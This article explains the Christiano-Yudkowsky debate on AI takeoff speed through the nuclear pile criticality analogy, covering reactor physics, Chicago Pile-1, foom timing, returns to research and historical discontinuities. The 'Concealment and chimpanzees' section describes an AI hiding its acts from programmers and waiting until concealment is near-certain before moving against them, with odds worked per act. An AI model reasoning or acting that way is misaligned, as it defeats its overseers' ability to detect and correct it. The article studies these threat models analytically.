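# Paul Christiano's gradualist replies to the nuclear criticality analogy for AI takeoff

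## How a nuclear pile goes critical, and what Yudkowsky takes from it

The nuclear criticality analogy compares an AI system that improves itself to a nuclear pile, the early name for a reactor. A pile does little as its builders add uranium, until it passes a critical point and the reaction grows without their help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used the comparison since 2008 to argue that AI could go from modest abilities to overwhelming ones very quickly. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human usefulness to far beyond it, and "foom" is Yudkowsky's word for self-improvement so fast that it outruns human control. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, defends gradualism, the view that AI's abilities and effects grow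 fairly continuously, so that smaller effects of the same kind precede the large ones. He set out the case in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a chat channel and argued about it with Christiano, and MIRI published the transcript that November. Both think advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether smaller effects of the same kind would come first.

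Christiano proposed a test to separate the two views. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by present standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about whether a four-year doubling will come first. Yudkowsky thinks it won't, because he expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds.

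Christiano never treated a slow takeoff as certain. In a comment on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he said he gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance when he wrote the essay, and raised that to between 40 and 50%. (*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, puts it at about a third.) He put nearly all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, and his arithmetic shows how a smooth process can land on either side. If AI can replace human labour one for one and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI went from almost nothing to matching humans, which, with a little ordinary growth, had already doubled the economy once, so takeoff is just slow enough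 to pass the test. If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, takeoff fails the test. AI Impacts, a research group, checked the test against estimates of past world output and found two apparent failures, both around the agricultural revolution, where the estimates are very rough.

### The multiplication factor

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron may split, or fission, and release more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation of this chain for each neutron in the generation before. It depends on how many neutrons leak out of the pile or are absorbed by material that does not fission. When k = 1, the neutron population stays constant, a condition that the U.S. Department of Energy's handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) defines as critical. The pile is subcritical if k is below 1,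 so that each generation is smaller than the last, and supercritical if k is above 1. One neutron has, on average, kⁿ descendants in the nth generation after it.

How fast the neutron population grows also depends on the generation time, the average time from one generation to the next. For k slightly above 1, the population doubles in about 0.69 × (generation time) / (k − 1). The neutron populations in two piles with the same k can therefore grow at very different speeds.

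A subcritical pile multiplies the neutrons it gets from a steady source. If the source adds S neutrons in every generation, the pile holds those S, plus kS descended from the previous batch, plus k²S from the batch before that, and so on, a series that adds up to S/(1 − k). The handbook's page on the *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* gives an example with 100 source neutrons per generation and k = 0.6, where the total goes 100, 160, 196, 218 and settles at 250. The pile multiplies its source by 10 at k = 0.9 and by 100 at k = 0.99. The closer k is to 1, the more a further increase in k raises the output, and the longer the output takes to settle.

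In the 2021 exchange Yudkowsky picked k = 0.999 and k = 1.001 to illustrate his point. Start each pile with a single neutron and wait 10,000 generations. At 0.999 the expected number left is about 0.00005. At 1.001 it is about 22,000. With a source that adds one neutron per generation, the totals run as follows:

| Generations | Total at k = 0.999 | Total at k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
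| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (level) | 21.9 million (still growing) |

After 100 generations, an observer would struggle to tell the two piles apart. Over any fixed period, the output varies continuously with k, and the enormous gap appears only because one process keeps growing after the other stops. Yudkowsky is right that a difference of 0.002 in k can matter more than anything before it, but how abrupt the crossing looks from outside depends on how long 10,000 generations take.

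### Chicago Pile-1

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first pile to reach k = 1 in a racquets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium, in November and early December 1942. They did not stumble on the critical point. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) counts thirty subcritical piles that the project built beforehand to take measurements. As the final pile rose, layer by layer, the team kept measuring the neutron activity inside it. Since the multiplication is 1/(1 − k), its inverse is simply 1 − k, which falls to zero at criticality. Reactor operators still use this: the 1993 handbook has trainees plot the inverse of the multiplication and read off where the line will hit zero. Fermi plotted a related quantity, an effective radius that he computed for the pile after each layer. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison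 of wartime pile projects, he could tell by late November that the pile would become critical when the 56th layer was complete. The 57th, which the crew laid on the last night, held only graphite. (Yudkowsky's retelling puts the threshold between layers 56 and 57, a slip that does no harm to his argument.)

The crew kept the finished pile from starting with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Smyth notes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, that any one strip could hold the pile below critical. On 2 December the crew drew out the last rod in steps. Each time, the counters sped up and then levelled off, as the formula for a subcritical pile requires, and Fermi predicted where the pen on the chart recorder would stop. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod out another foot and told a colleague that this time the trace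 would keep climbing, which it did. He let the pile run for twenty-eight minutes and estimated that its power had by then reached about half a watt.

The Nuclear Museum, a history site on the atomic age, gives k on that day as 1.0006, and Yudkowsky adds that the intensity doubled every two minutes. The two figures are consistent. At k = 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second.

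A tenth of a second is long by nuclear standards. Fission releases almost all its neutrons, the prompt neutrons, within a trillionth of a second, but a few delayed neutrons emerge seconds later from the decay of the fragments and raise the average. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a wartime Los Alamos report, explains that every reactor up to then had depended partly on delayed neutrons. This made them easy to control, because the reaction in a slightly supercritical pile took minutes, or perhaps seconds, to double. Once k is high enough for prompt neutrons to sustain the chain alone, the doubling time drops to a small fraction of a second. A bomb has to work in that range, and *Critical Assemblies* (2021), a history of the Los Alamos experiments, dates the first tests there to 1945. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's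 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the margin between criticality and prompt criticality as 0.65%, of which Fermi used about a tenth.

### From the pile to self-improving AI

Yudkowsky introduced the comparison in November 2008 in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a blog post in his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, an earlier defender of gradualism. The post explains how steady effort can yield sudden results, including through cycles, in which a process feeds its output back in as input. Yudkowsky used the pile to show that a repeating process can produce a discontinuity, since the same bricks and the same physics behave quite differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.9994 than at 1.0006. He wrote that Fermi would have endangered Chicago's students if he had merely assumed that 57 layers would act much like 56.

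Yudkowsky called the analogy to AI "inexact." He pointed out that each neutron splits a nucleus in the same way as the last, but a programmer, human or machine, cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so growth would be less regular than in uranium. He thought one could still ask, at a coarse enough scale, what the AI's average multiplication factor was.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast that as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself. In his announcement of the report, he took the growth of hominid brains as evidence that the fitness returns on extra brain size were rising, presumably because the wiring was getting better. The report treats these as open problems for economic modelling and historical evidence, which matters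 to the later dispute. By 2021 Yudkowsky was using the pile to make a quicker argument. Christiano had written that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it, and Yudkowsky replied with 0.999 and 1.001, multiplication factors just below and just above the critical value of 1.

Laid out as an argument, the analogy runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems come to do AI research, so some of what they produce goes into making AI better.
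2. Each improvement leads, on average, to some number of further improvements of similar worth. This number plays the part of k.
3. Human developers push the number up as they build more capable systems, much as Fermi's crew added layers.
4. Below 1, self-improvement multiplies what the humans put in and then levels off. Above 1, it continues without them.
5. A generation of machine improvements takes far less time than people need to notice and respond.

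Therefore a small step in development could carry AI from an apparently manageable state into growth that nobody can stop.

The pile supports the fourth premise well but doesn't support the fifth. After Chicago Pile-1 passed k = 1, its power took two minutes to double and was still too low to light a torch bulb. The doubling was slow because fission happens to release some neutrons late. Whether AI research has similar delays, such as long training runs or experiments that must wait for hardware, is a question about AI that facts about uranium can't answer.

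The pile also differs from self-improving AI in what sets the rate of growth. The layout of the pile's material set k, which stayed about the same over that half-hour as the neutrons multiplied. A self-improving AI would change its own rate of growth as it grew. That could make AI more explosive than the pile if better systems find improvements more easily, or less explosive if the easy improvements run out first, and the analogy doesn't show which would happen.

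One reader of the 2008 post objected that Fermi had a quantitative model and predicted the result, whereas Yudkowsky was giving general warnings that confident forecasts can go wrong. Another added that Yudkowsky had yet to produce a model that would put numbers on his own prediction. The supplement to the book grants that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi modelled his pile, but argues that this ignorance is the danger, because a team without Fermi's theory would have kept adding bricks. That is a fair point about safety, but it gives no reason to think that the threshold for AI is sharp.

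### Two discontinuities

Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), written for AI Impacts, distinguishes two nuclear jumps that suggest different lessons. Yudkowsky's analogy concerns the first, in which a single pile goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as its builders add material. The second is the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear bombs. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful.

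Grace argued that the behaviour of individual piles accounts for only a tiny part of the historical jump from TNT to the atomic bomb, even if the need for a critical mass made weak nuclear weapons impossible. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. If weak nuclear explosives had been possible and had improved steadily over those years, each year would still have contained roughly a thousand years' worth of progress at the old rate. A 4,500-fold gain over seven years means more than tripling every year, whereas earlier explosives had never reached twice the power of TNT.

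Grace attributed the rest to energy scales. Older explosives also used chain reactions, but these were chemical and released vastly less energy than nuclear reactions, with nothing in between. She saw no obvious counterpart to that gap in AI. She warned readers against relying on a vague memory that AI resembles nuclear weapons, and that nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, to conclude that AI will too.

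Her argument doesn't affect the five premises above, because it is about the history of explosives and they are about feedback. It does mean that evidence about fission weapons can't be used to support the argument from the pile, or the reverse, and Yudkowsky has used both. When Christiano asked in his essay for historical examples of sudden breakthroughs, Yudkowsky listed fission weapons, and a few lines later he cited a pile reaching criticality. The weapons are evidence about how often technologies jump, and Christiano himself counts them as the biggest exception to his rule. The pile illustrates a mechanism, and its strength as an analogy depends on whether AI systems just below the threshold would already have large effects.

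## Whether weaker self-improving systems would come first

Christiano responds to the nuclear pile analogy by arguing that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post that introduced the 2018 essay, argues that cruder versions of a technology are easier to build, and that a cruder AI would also improve itself, only more slowly. If he is right, AI will have been speeding up research and changing the world for years before runaway self-improvement is possible. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems come first, but disputes how much earlier they would arrive and whether they would have much effect.

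### Time to foom

A week after going through the essay, Yudkowsky talked with Christiano again, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. In the transcript, Christiano suggested asking of any AI system how long it would take to foom. He expected the answer to fall along "a nice graph", perhaps halving each year at the current pace of hardware and software progress. Cotra asked about takeoffs lasting from two hours to two years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that can foom in two years would come before one that can do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but doubted that the slower AI would clearly come more than two years earlier.

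Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, or thirteen years on Christiano's guess, and somebody would have used one of the slower systems in that time. He had made the same point in the earlier exchange about an AI able to foom in a day (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano said that an AI able to foom in a month would have existed years before it, and would have been the one to foom.

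The same reasoning gives the crossover point, when AI-driven AI progress becomes as fast as human-driven AI progress. Suppose a system launched today would need four years to foom, and that time halves each year. A system launched next year would need only two years, so it would finish a year earlier. At that rate, the first system to finish would be the one launched when the time to foom has fallen to about 1.4 years. Systems that human researchers build in the meantime would overtake anything launched sooner. If the time to foom halved every month, the first system to finish would need about six weeks. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on how quickly the time to foom falls just before the crossover.

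Christiano illustrated this with a simplified model in which the contributions of humans and AI to AI research add together. AI output doubles every year while humans drive progress. Once AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. He thought it more likely that humans and AI working together would outpace AI alone, in which case research would speed up before AI on its own could match human researchers.

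Christiano also allowed that a rapid rise in investment near the end could make AI progress less gradual. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing or able. Fermi's finished pile was in a similar state, since only the cadmium kept it below critical.

### Whether GPT-3 could foom

Cotra asked whether the AI systems of 2021 could foom in any finite time. Christiano thought that building a self-improving system from them would be a big engineering project, which nobody would bother with because the result would be too slow to be useful. Yudkowsky disagreed about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He didn't think it would foom even if it had 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as long to think as the systems of thirty years later, the same factor as thirty yearly halvings. Christiano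 conceded that GPT-3 as it stood would only keep generating web pages. But he attributed this to its not "wanting" to foom, which he considered separate from whether it was smart enough to foom fast.

Eight days later, in a longer discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano went further and said GPT-3 would foom with very little engineering effort, only much more slowly than humans did. He added that one could fairly say it wouldn't, since its computers would break before it worked out how to repair them. But he expected AI to be able to repair computers faster than they break long before it could outrun human civilization, which he saw as the threshold that mattered.

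An AI that repairs its computers just as fast as they break is like a nuclear pile at k = 1. Christiano thinks AI passes that point early, with little effect because human progress is so much faster. The claim about GPT-3 is hard to accept, because a system that makes mistakes it can't recognize may stay stuck however long it runs. Christiano himself said that running GPT-3 for vastly longer would bring diminishing returns. But his argument only requires some later system that can improve itself without help while still being too slow to compete with people.

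Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how the time to foom changes as systems get stronger. Both think it is infinite for a weak enough system and finite for a strong enough one. Yudkowsky expects it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expects it to drop to a large number and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement that mattered.

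### What the pile supports

Yudkowsky compared k = 0.999 with k = 1.001 to argue that a small change in the design of a feedback loop can produce a large change in its output. He said there was an almost critical pile in Chicago one hour before there was a critical one. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come a month, or an hour, before AI that is great at it. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own minds to being barely able to build AI, a very short time by evolutionary standards.

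Cotra's question also applies to Fermi's pile. If a foom is a millionfold increase in neutrons, it takes about twenty doublings. At k = 1.0006, where Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, that takes 40 minutes. At 1.0001 it takes four hours, at 1.00001 about 40 hours, and at or below 1 it never happens. As k rises past 1, the time to foom drops from infinity to very large numbers and then keeps falling, which is the pattern Christiano expects for AI. Between Yudkowsky's values of 0.999 and 1.001, a pile can grow arbitrarily slowly.

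Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on how fast the builders passed through that range. When the crew pulled the rod out another foot, the pile went from never fooming to fooming within the hour. Going about ten times as far past k = 1 would have made the pile prompt critical, and it would have foomed much faster. An AI's time to foom would likewise depend on how far past the threshold its developers went in one step and how long each round of improvement took.

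Before k reached 1, only people taking measurements could tell that the pile was approaching criticality. AI research may have a similar multiplier. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is the formula for a subcritical pile with f in place of k. Research goes twice as fast when f is 50%, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

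This supports Christiano's view that a weaker system would already have large effects. In the earlier exchange, he asked Yudkowsky to grant that some AI would double the speed of further AI progress, after which the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. But most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, and if AI went from doing half the work to doing all of it in a month, the twofold speed-up would give hardly any warning. Yudkowsky asked whether the doubling had to include journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant overall output, including any real-world bottlenecks, and that he would have been wrong if a human gatekeeper kept the doubling from ever happening.

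### Concealment and chimpanzees

In his other objection, Yudkowsky distinguished design precursors, which have most of the later system's technology, from impact precursors, which have a sizeable part of its effect. He accused Christiano of establishing that there would be design precursors and then assuming that they would also be impact precursors. As an example, he said that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

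His example from AI is a system's ability to hide what it is doing from its programmers. Before an AI can hide everything, perhaps only two hours before, there will be one that can hide 95% of the meaning of its acts. That earlier AI won't move against the programmers because it doesn't want to get caught, even though it is nearly as capable as the one that will.

A 95% chance of escaping notice on each act might not be enough, because a plan that takes sixty acts would then have less than a 5% chance of staying hidden throughout. At 99.9% per act, the chance is about 94%. So a cautious AI could have good reason to do nothing until it was very good at hiding. This reasoning depends on the AI judging its own abilities correctly. An AI that overrated its ability to hide would act too early and get caught, which would be the kind of warning Christiano expects. Concealment also has no bearing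 on whether AI speeds up research that its operators have asked it to do.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, because it involves actual intelligence. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls human "brain tech", but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano called this the best argument for a fast takeoff, though still a weak one. He argued that evolution selects for immediate reproductive advantage, so it didn't make chimpanzees better at scientific progress, even if that would have helped them eventually. The power of human groups over chimpanzee groups was almost a side effect. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Christiano thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in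 the world of 2018.

Yudkowsky accepted that selecting for general ability should change the curve somewhat. But he argued that a small change in design can open up many fields at once, because evolution got from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans with fairly few genetic changes. In their debate, he objected that Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently. The difference in selection makes the chimpanzee case less informative about AI, but it isn't evidence that AI will develop gradually. Yudkowsky is right about that, so the evidence for gradualism has to come from elsewhere.

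Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how small the change from chimpanzees to humans was. Christiano thought the difference was mostly brain size, plus other changes of a kind already under way in primates. Primate and bird brains had both been growing at an accelerating rate, which suggested to him that the important threshold came well before humans. Yudkowsky answered that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, so size cannot be enough without good algorithms. Cotra pointed out that this supported new algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, but did not yet support a major one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require a major new algorithm at that stage in the same way, though he still expected many changes to brain circuitry during it. Those changes would make it harder to explain the human case by a single missing component.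 Yudkowsky had told Cotra earlier that if raw brain size explained most of the transition, it would be "a pretty different world", and would affect his views on takeoff.

In another of the 2021 conversations, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued to Yudkowsky that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human foom, and that training an AI would involve no such shift. A language model trained on human writing already starts with much of that culture. Yudkowsky answered that AI has its own advantages, because developers can run more of it, and human brains can't be scaled up or combined in that way.

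Christiano used human evolution as an example of the crossover point. He guessed that humans were smart enough to foom over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution was taking to improve their minds appreciably. He reasoned that if humans had been slower, a smarter successor would have overtaken them, and if they had been faster, a less intelligent ancestor would have foomed first. He held this view less firmly than his view of AI, because natural selection doesn't optimize for fooming. Yudkowsky asked when hominid intelligence had ever been exactly as fast as evolution, which nobody has the measurements to answer.

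### Returns to research

The corresponding question for AI is easier to measure. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* disputes the usual argument that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI can design a better one, which can design its own successor, and so on. This argument leaves out how much harder each successor might be to design. Economists' growth models account for that with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of chips can do.

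Suppose AI has taken over AI research, so that research input rises in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but research also goes twice as fast. The doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first takes 12 months, the rest go as follows:

| r | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | Total for the first ten |
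|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.0 months | 26 months | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 11.3 months | 6.4 months | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 11 days | 3.3 years |
| No diminishing returns | 6 months | 9 hours | 2 years |

Growth slows down below r = 1 and speeds up above it, but this threshold is less abrupt than k = 1. A pile with k below 1 levels off, while software with r below 1 keeps improving, though each doubling takes longer than the last. Just above r = 1, growth accelerates so slowly that people would have years to see it happening. A takeoff over weeks needs r well above 1, a large initial jump in research speed, or both. Christiano's six months and three months match the bottom row, in which no doubling is harder than the one before. With diminishing returns, his series would require something more, such as a growing supply of chips.

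Whether r exceeds 1 is an empirical question. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how quickly research effort has improved AI algorithms and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in the model above means r greater than 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more sceptical, describing the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain because it rests on weak data and misspecified models. It calls for targeted experiments. The uncertainty matters because r differs by only 0.2 between the first and third rows of the table.

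One problem is that researchers and the computing power for their experiments have grown together, so past progress doesn't show what extra researchers could achieve without more computing power. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to run. Research input would then rise more slowly than software efficiency, and the doubling times in the table would be too short.

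Eth and Davidson considered this objection, along with the related one that training a new AI system from scratch takes months. These delays limit the speed of AI research much as delayed neutrons limited that of Fermi's pile. Doublings can't come every eleven days if each one needs a three-month training run. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so they expect that both could get progressively faster. Training runs would get faster only if developers used the efficiency gains to shorten them, rather than to train more capable models for just as long.

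*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also accounts for the initial speed-up from automating AI research and the distance to the physical limits of software efficiency. Davidson gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If Christiano's series of doublings continued, with each taking half as long as the last, ten would fit into the year after the crossover, each worth a year of progress at the old rate. His illustration of gradualism therefore ends in an explosion at least as fast as the one Davidson considers about 20% likely.

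## Why nuclear weapons may be an exception among technologies

Christiano's other reply to the pile analogy doesn't depend on how self-improvement works. He argues from the history of technology, and in a comment on one of the published transcripts he reduced the argument to three claims:

1. If something is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it, often by different routes.
2. In fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual by most measures.
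3. Nobody has said much about why AI should be an exception, whereas for nuclear weapons one can give excellent reasons.

Christiano concluded that AI will probably progress gradually too. He added that Yudkowsky's criticality argument doesn't work unless one rejects the first two claims altogether. The idea seems to be that a valuable threshold attracts many teams. Each would push AI towards k = 1, a little ahead of the last and profiting from what its subcritical systems could do, so nobody would leap from far below the threshold to far above it.

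Christiano's claims are about most progress, so they allow for exceptions, and the criticality argument is a reason to think AI might be one. Someone could accept his claims and still hold that feedback makes AI different. To rule that out, Christiano also needs his argument that weaker self-improving systems would come first. He predicted only that AI performance would grow fairly continuously. He did not predict that AI would be safe, or even that its risks would emerge gradually.

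### The record of jumps

The most thorough test of the claim about gradual progress is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. For each data point, it extrapolates earlier progress and calculates how many years early the new result came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A jump to 800 is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The investigation calls a discontinuity large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the new point clearly broke with the earlier trend.

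*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German First World War gun that fired shells 25 miles up), the first intercontinental missiles, a high-temperature superconductor and nuclear weapons. Another 53 events caused smaller or less clear-cut jumps. Nuclear weapons came about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

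On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, so most progress was gradual by that standard. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. The researchers treat that share as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because they had looked for trends that might contain them. Nuño Sempere, who had also contributed cases to the project, tried a less selective sample of 50 technologies and judged that 12 had plausibly seen a big discontinuity. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or 8%.

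Christiano's claim is specifically about fields with a lot of spending and impact, where the evidence is thinner. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps become rarer as people put more effort into improving a measure. Jumps were more common in individual features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in how well it did its job. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less robust ones, against 0.7 for the other trends. The Great Eastern ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to hit much smaller than a city. Those cases fit Christiano's claim, because few people had much reason to push the record in small steps. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles fit it less well, because they came out of large state weapons programmes with extremely high stakes.

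Some of the ten jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped. A ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to reach another continent, so the first intercontinental missiles cut the time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. These cases are close to what Yudkowsky expects of AI, that a small technical step could have a huge effect. But Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have seen the jump coming, which is more like Christiano's picture.

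### What the bomb cost

In their September 2021 discussion, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expected AI to resemble early computers, aeroplanes, solar panels "or basically anything else", while Yudkowsky expected it to resemble nuclear weapons. Christiano regarded the bomb as the most extreme plausible case, but still thought it was less abrupt than the AI Yudkowsky had in mind. As Christiano and colleagues record, he stressed that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. (Grace puts the cost at about $23 billion in 2018 money.) He thought a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have bought a significant but not wild improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar.

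Christiano also thought it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country that spent so heavily on weapons. He first said that the United States was practically outspending the rest of the world, and that the project took a large fraction of its resources. He later corrected this, saying that the country accounted for only about 35% of world munitions spending and the project for a couple of per cent of the total. The correction weakens his point because it means that a project can transform its field with about 2% of the field's budget, even if tens of billions of dollars is more than a lone inventor could spend.

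Shortly before Christiano gave these figures, Yudkowsky had remarked that the right graph could make even the bomb look like business as usual, for instance one plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending. AI Impacts' results support him. The same weapons that were 7,000 years ahead in energy per weight showed no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence on cost is weak. Which measure matters depends on the question. An air force deciding how to spend its budget would care about cost, but the bomb also meant that one aircraft could destroy a city. Yudkowsky worries about what the first sufficiently capable AI system could do before anyone responds, and average cost-effectiveness is a poor measure of that.

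### New physics

Christiano's third claim is that the kind of reason that made nuclear weapons exceptional does not apply to AI. Christiano, Ngo and colleagues discussed this later that month, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed a thought experiment. An alien tells someone in 1800 that wholly new physics will one day allow bombs that can destroy cities. Bensinger asked how likely it is that the first such bomb will destroy the Earth. He thought the history of ships and buildings was nearly worthless for answering this, because the bomb's yield depends on the physics. He argued that the power of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can master new fields as people do, likewise depends on how general intelligence works and not on how much the first steam engine achieved.

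Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, preferred to start from a base rate. Suppose that one technology in twenty had made a jump of the relevant kind. He would then begin at about 5% and adjust as he learned more. "Entirely new physics" would be a good reason to move away from 5%, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. The human brain didn't strike him as a different kind of thing from the neural networks of the day, and he asked why AGI wouldn't be ordinary AI scaled up fairly continuously. (The one in twenty was a supposition, not a count.)

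Shah compared this to hearing that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton hidden in her house. Judging only by other people's houses, one should think the claim less than 10% likely to be true, but much more likely after learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

Bensinger said he was appealing to humans, a known case of general intelligence taking over the world, and not to unknown physics. He compared continuing to ask how often inventions take over the world to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, questioned this reasoning. He didn't see how a plausible story about unknown facts could justify giving such a jump more than a 5% chance without also justifying more than 5% for countless startups that say they are about to revolutionize their industries.

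Sempere objected that 5% was too low, since his own sample gave a much higher rate. Shah accepted 24%, or 12 in 50, as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history. But he replied that the dispute was about a jump near human-level AI, and a much larger one than most of Sempere's examples. He added that people had been working on AI for 60 years and had presumably found many of the easy improvements. Shah said these points would put his estimate well below 5% if he ignored the chance that his whole approach was mistaken.

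By the end, Shah and Bensinger were close to agreeing on the form of the argument. Shah accepted that reference classes are hard to use when new physics is involved, and said that they mostly disagreed about whether AGI involves anything similar. Bensinger's human precedent shows that general intelligence can have enormous effects, but it is weaker evidence that those effects will arrive suddenly when engineers build it, for the reasons Christiano gave about chimpanzees. Similarly, someone in 1800 could have inferred from the Sun that a far greater source of energy than gunpowder existed, but not whether the first weapon to use it would be small.

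### Crowded fields and AlphaGo

Christiano explains gradual progress by arguing that doing something valuable usually takes a lot of work and that bigger rewards attract more people to do it. By the time a technology matters a great deal, he expects the people at its frontier to have already made the easy improvements.

As a simple model, suppose a field advances one step each time its cumulative spending doubles. A team that spends $100 million in a field that has spent $10 million multiplies the total by eleven, which advances the field about three and a half steps at once. In a field that has already spent $100 billion, the same team adds about one seven-hundredth of a step.

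*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes another way progress in large fields becomes smoother. If progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, the lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel. With 100 equal and fully independent contributions, the total typically fluctuates a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a single contribution does. If every part must work before the whole does, a breakthrough in one part leaves the others as bottlenecks. The paper also draws on Grace's work for a fairly low base rate of jumps in AI, but warns that a big enough paradigm shift could create a new set of problems and a different rate of progress.

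Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample from AI is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano at first estimated that its progress was unremarkable. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the usual unit of handicap) a year since 1980. An early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the programs of four years before, and extra computing power explained one of those stones. But a later version that taught itself gained about eight more stones, and Christiano granted that DeepMind had ended up about five years ahead of the competition.

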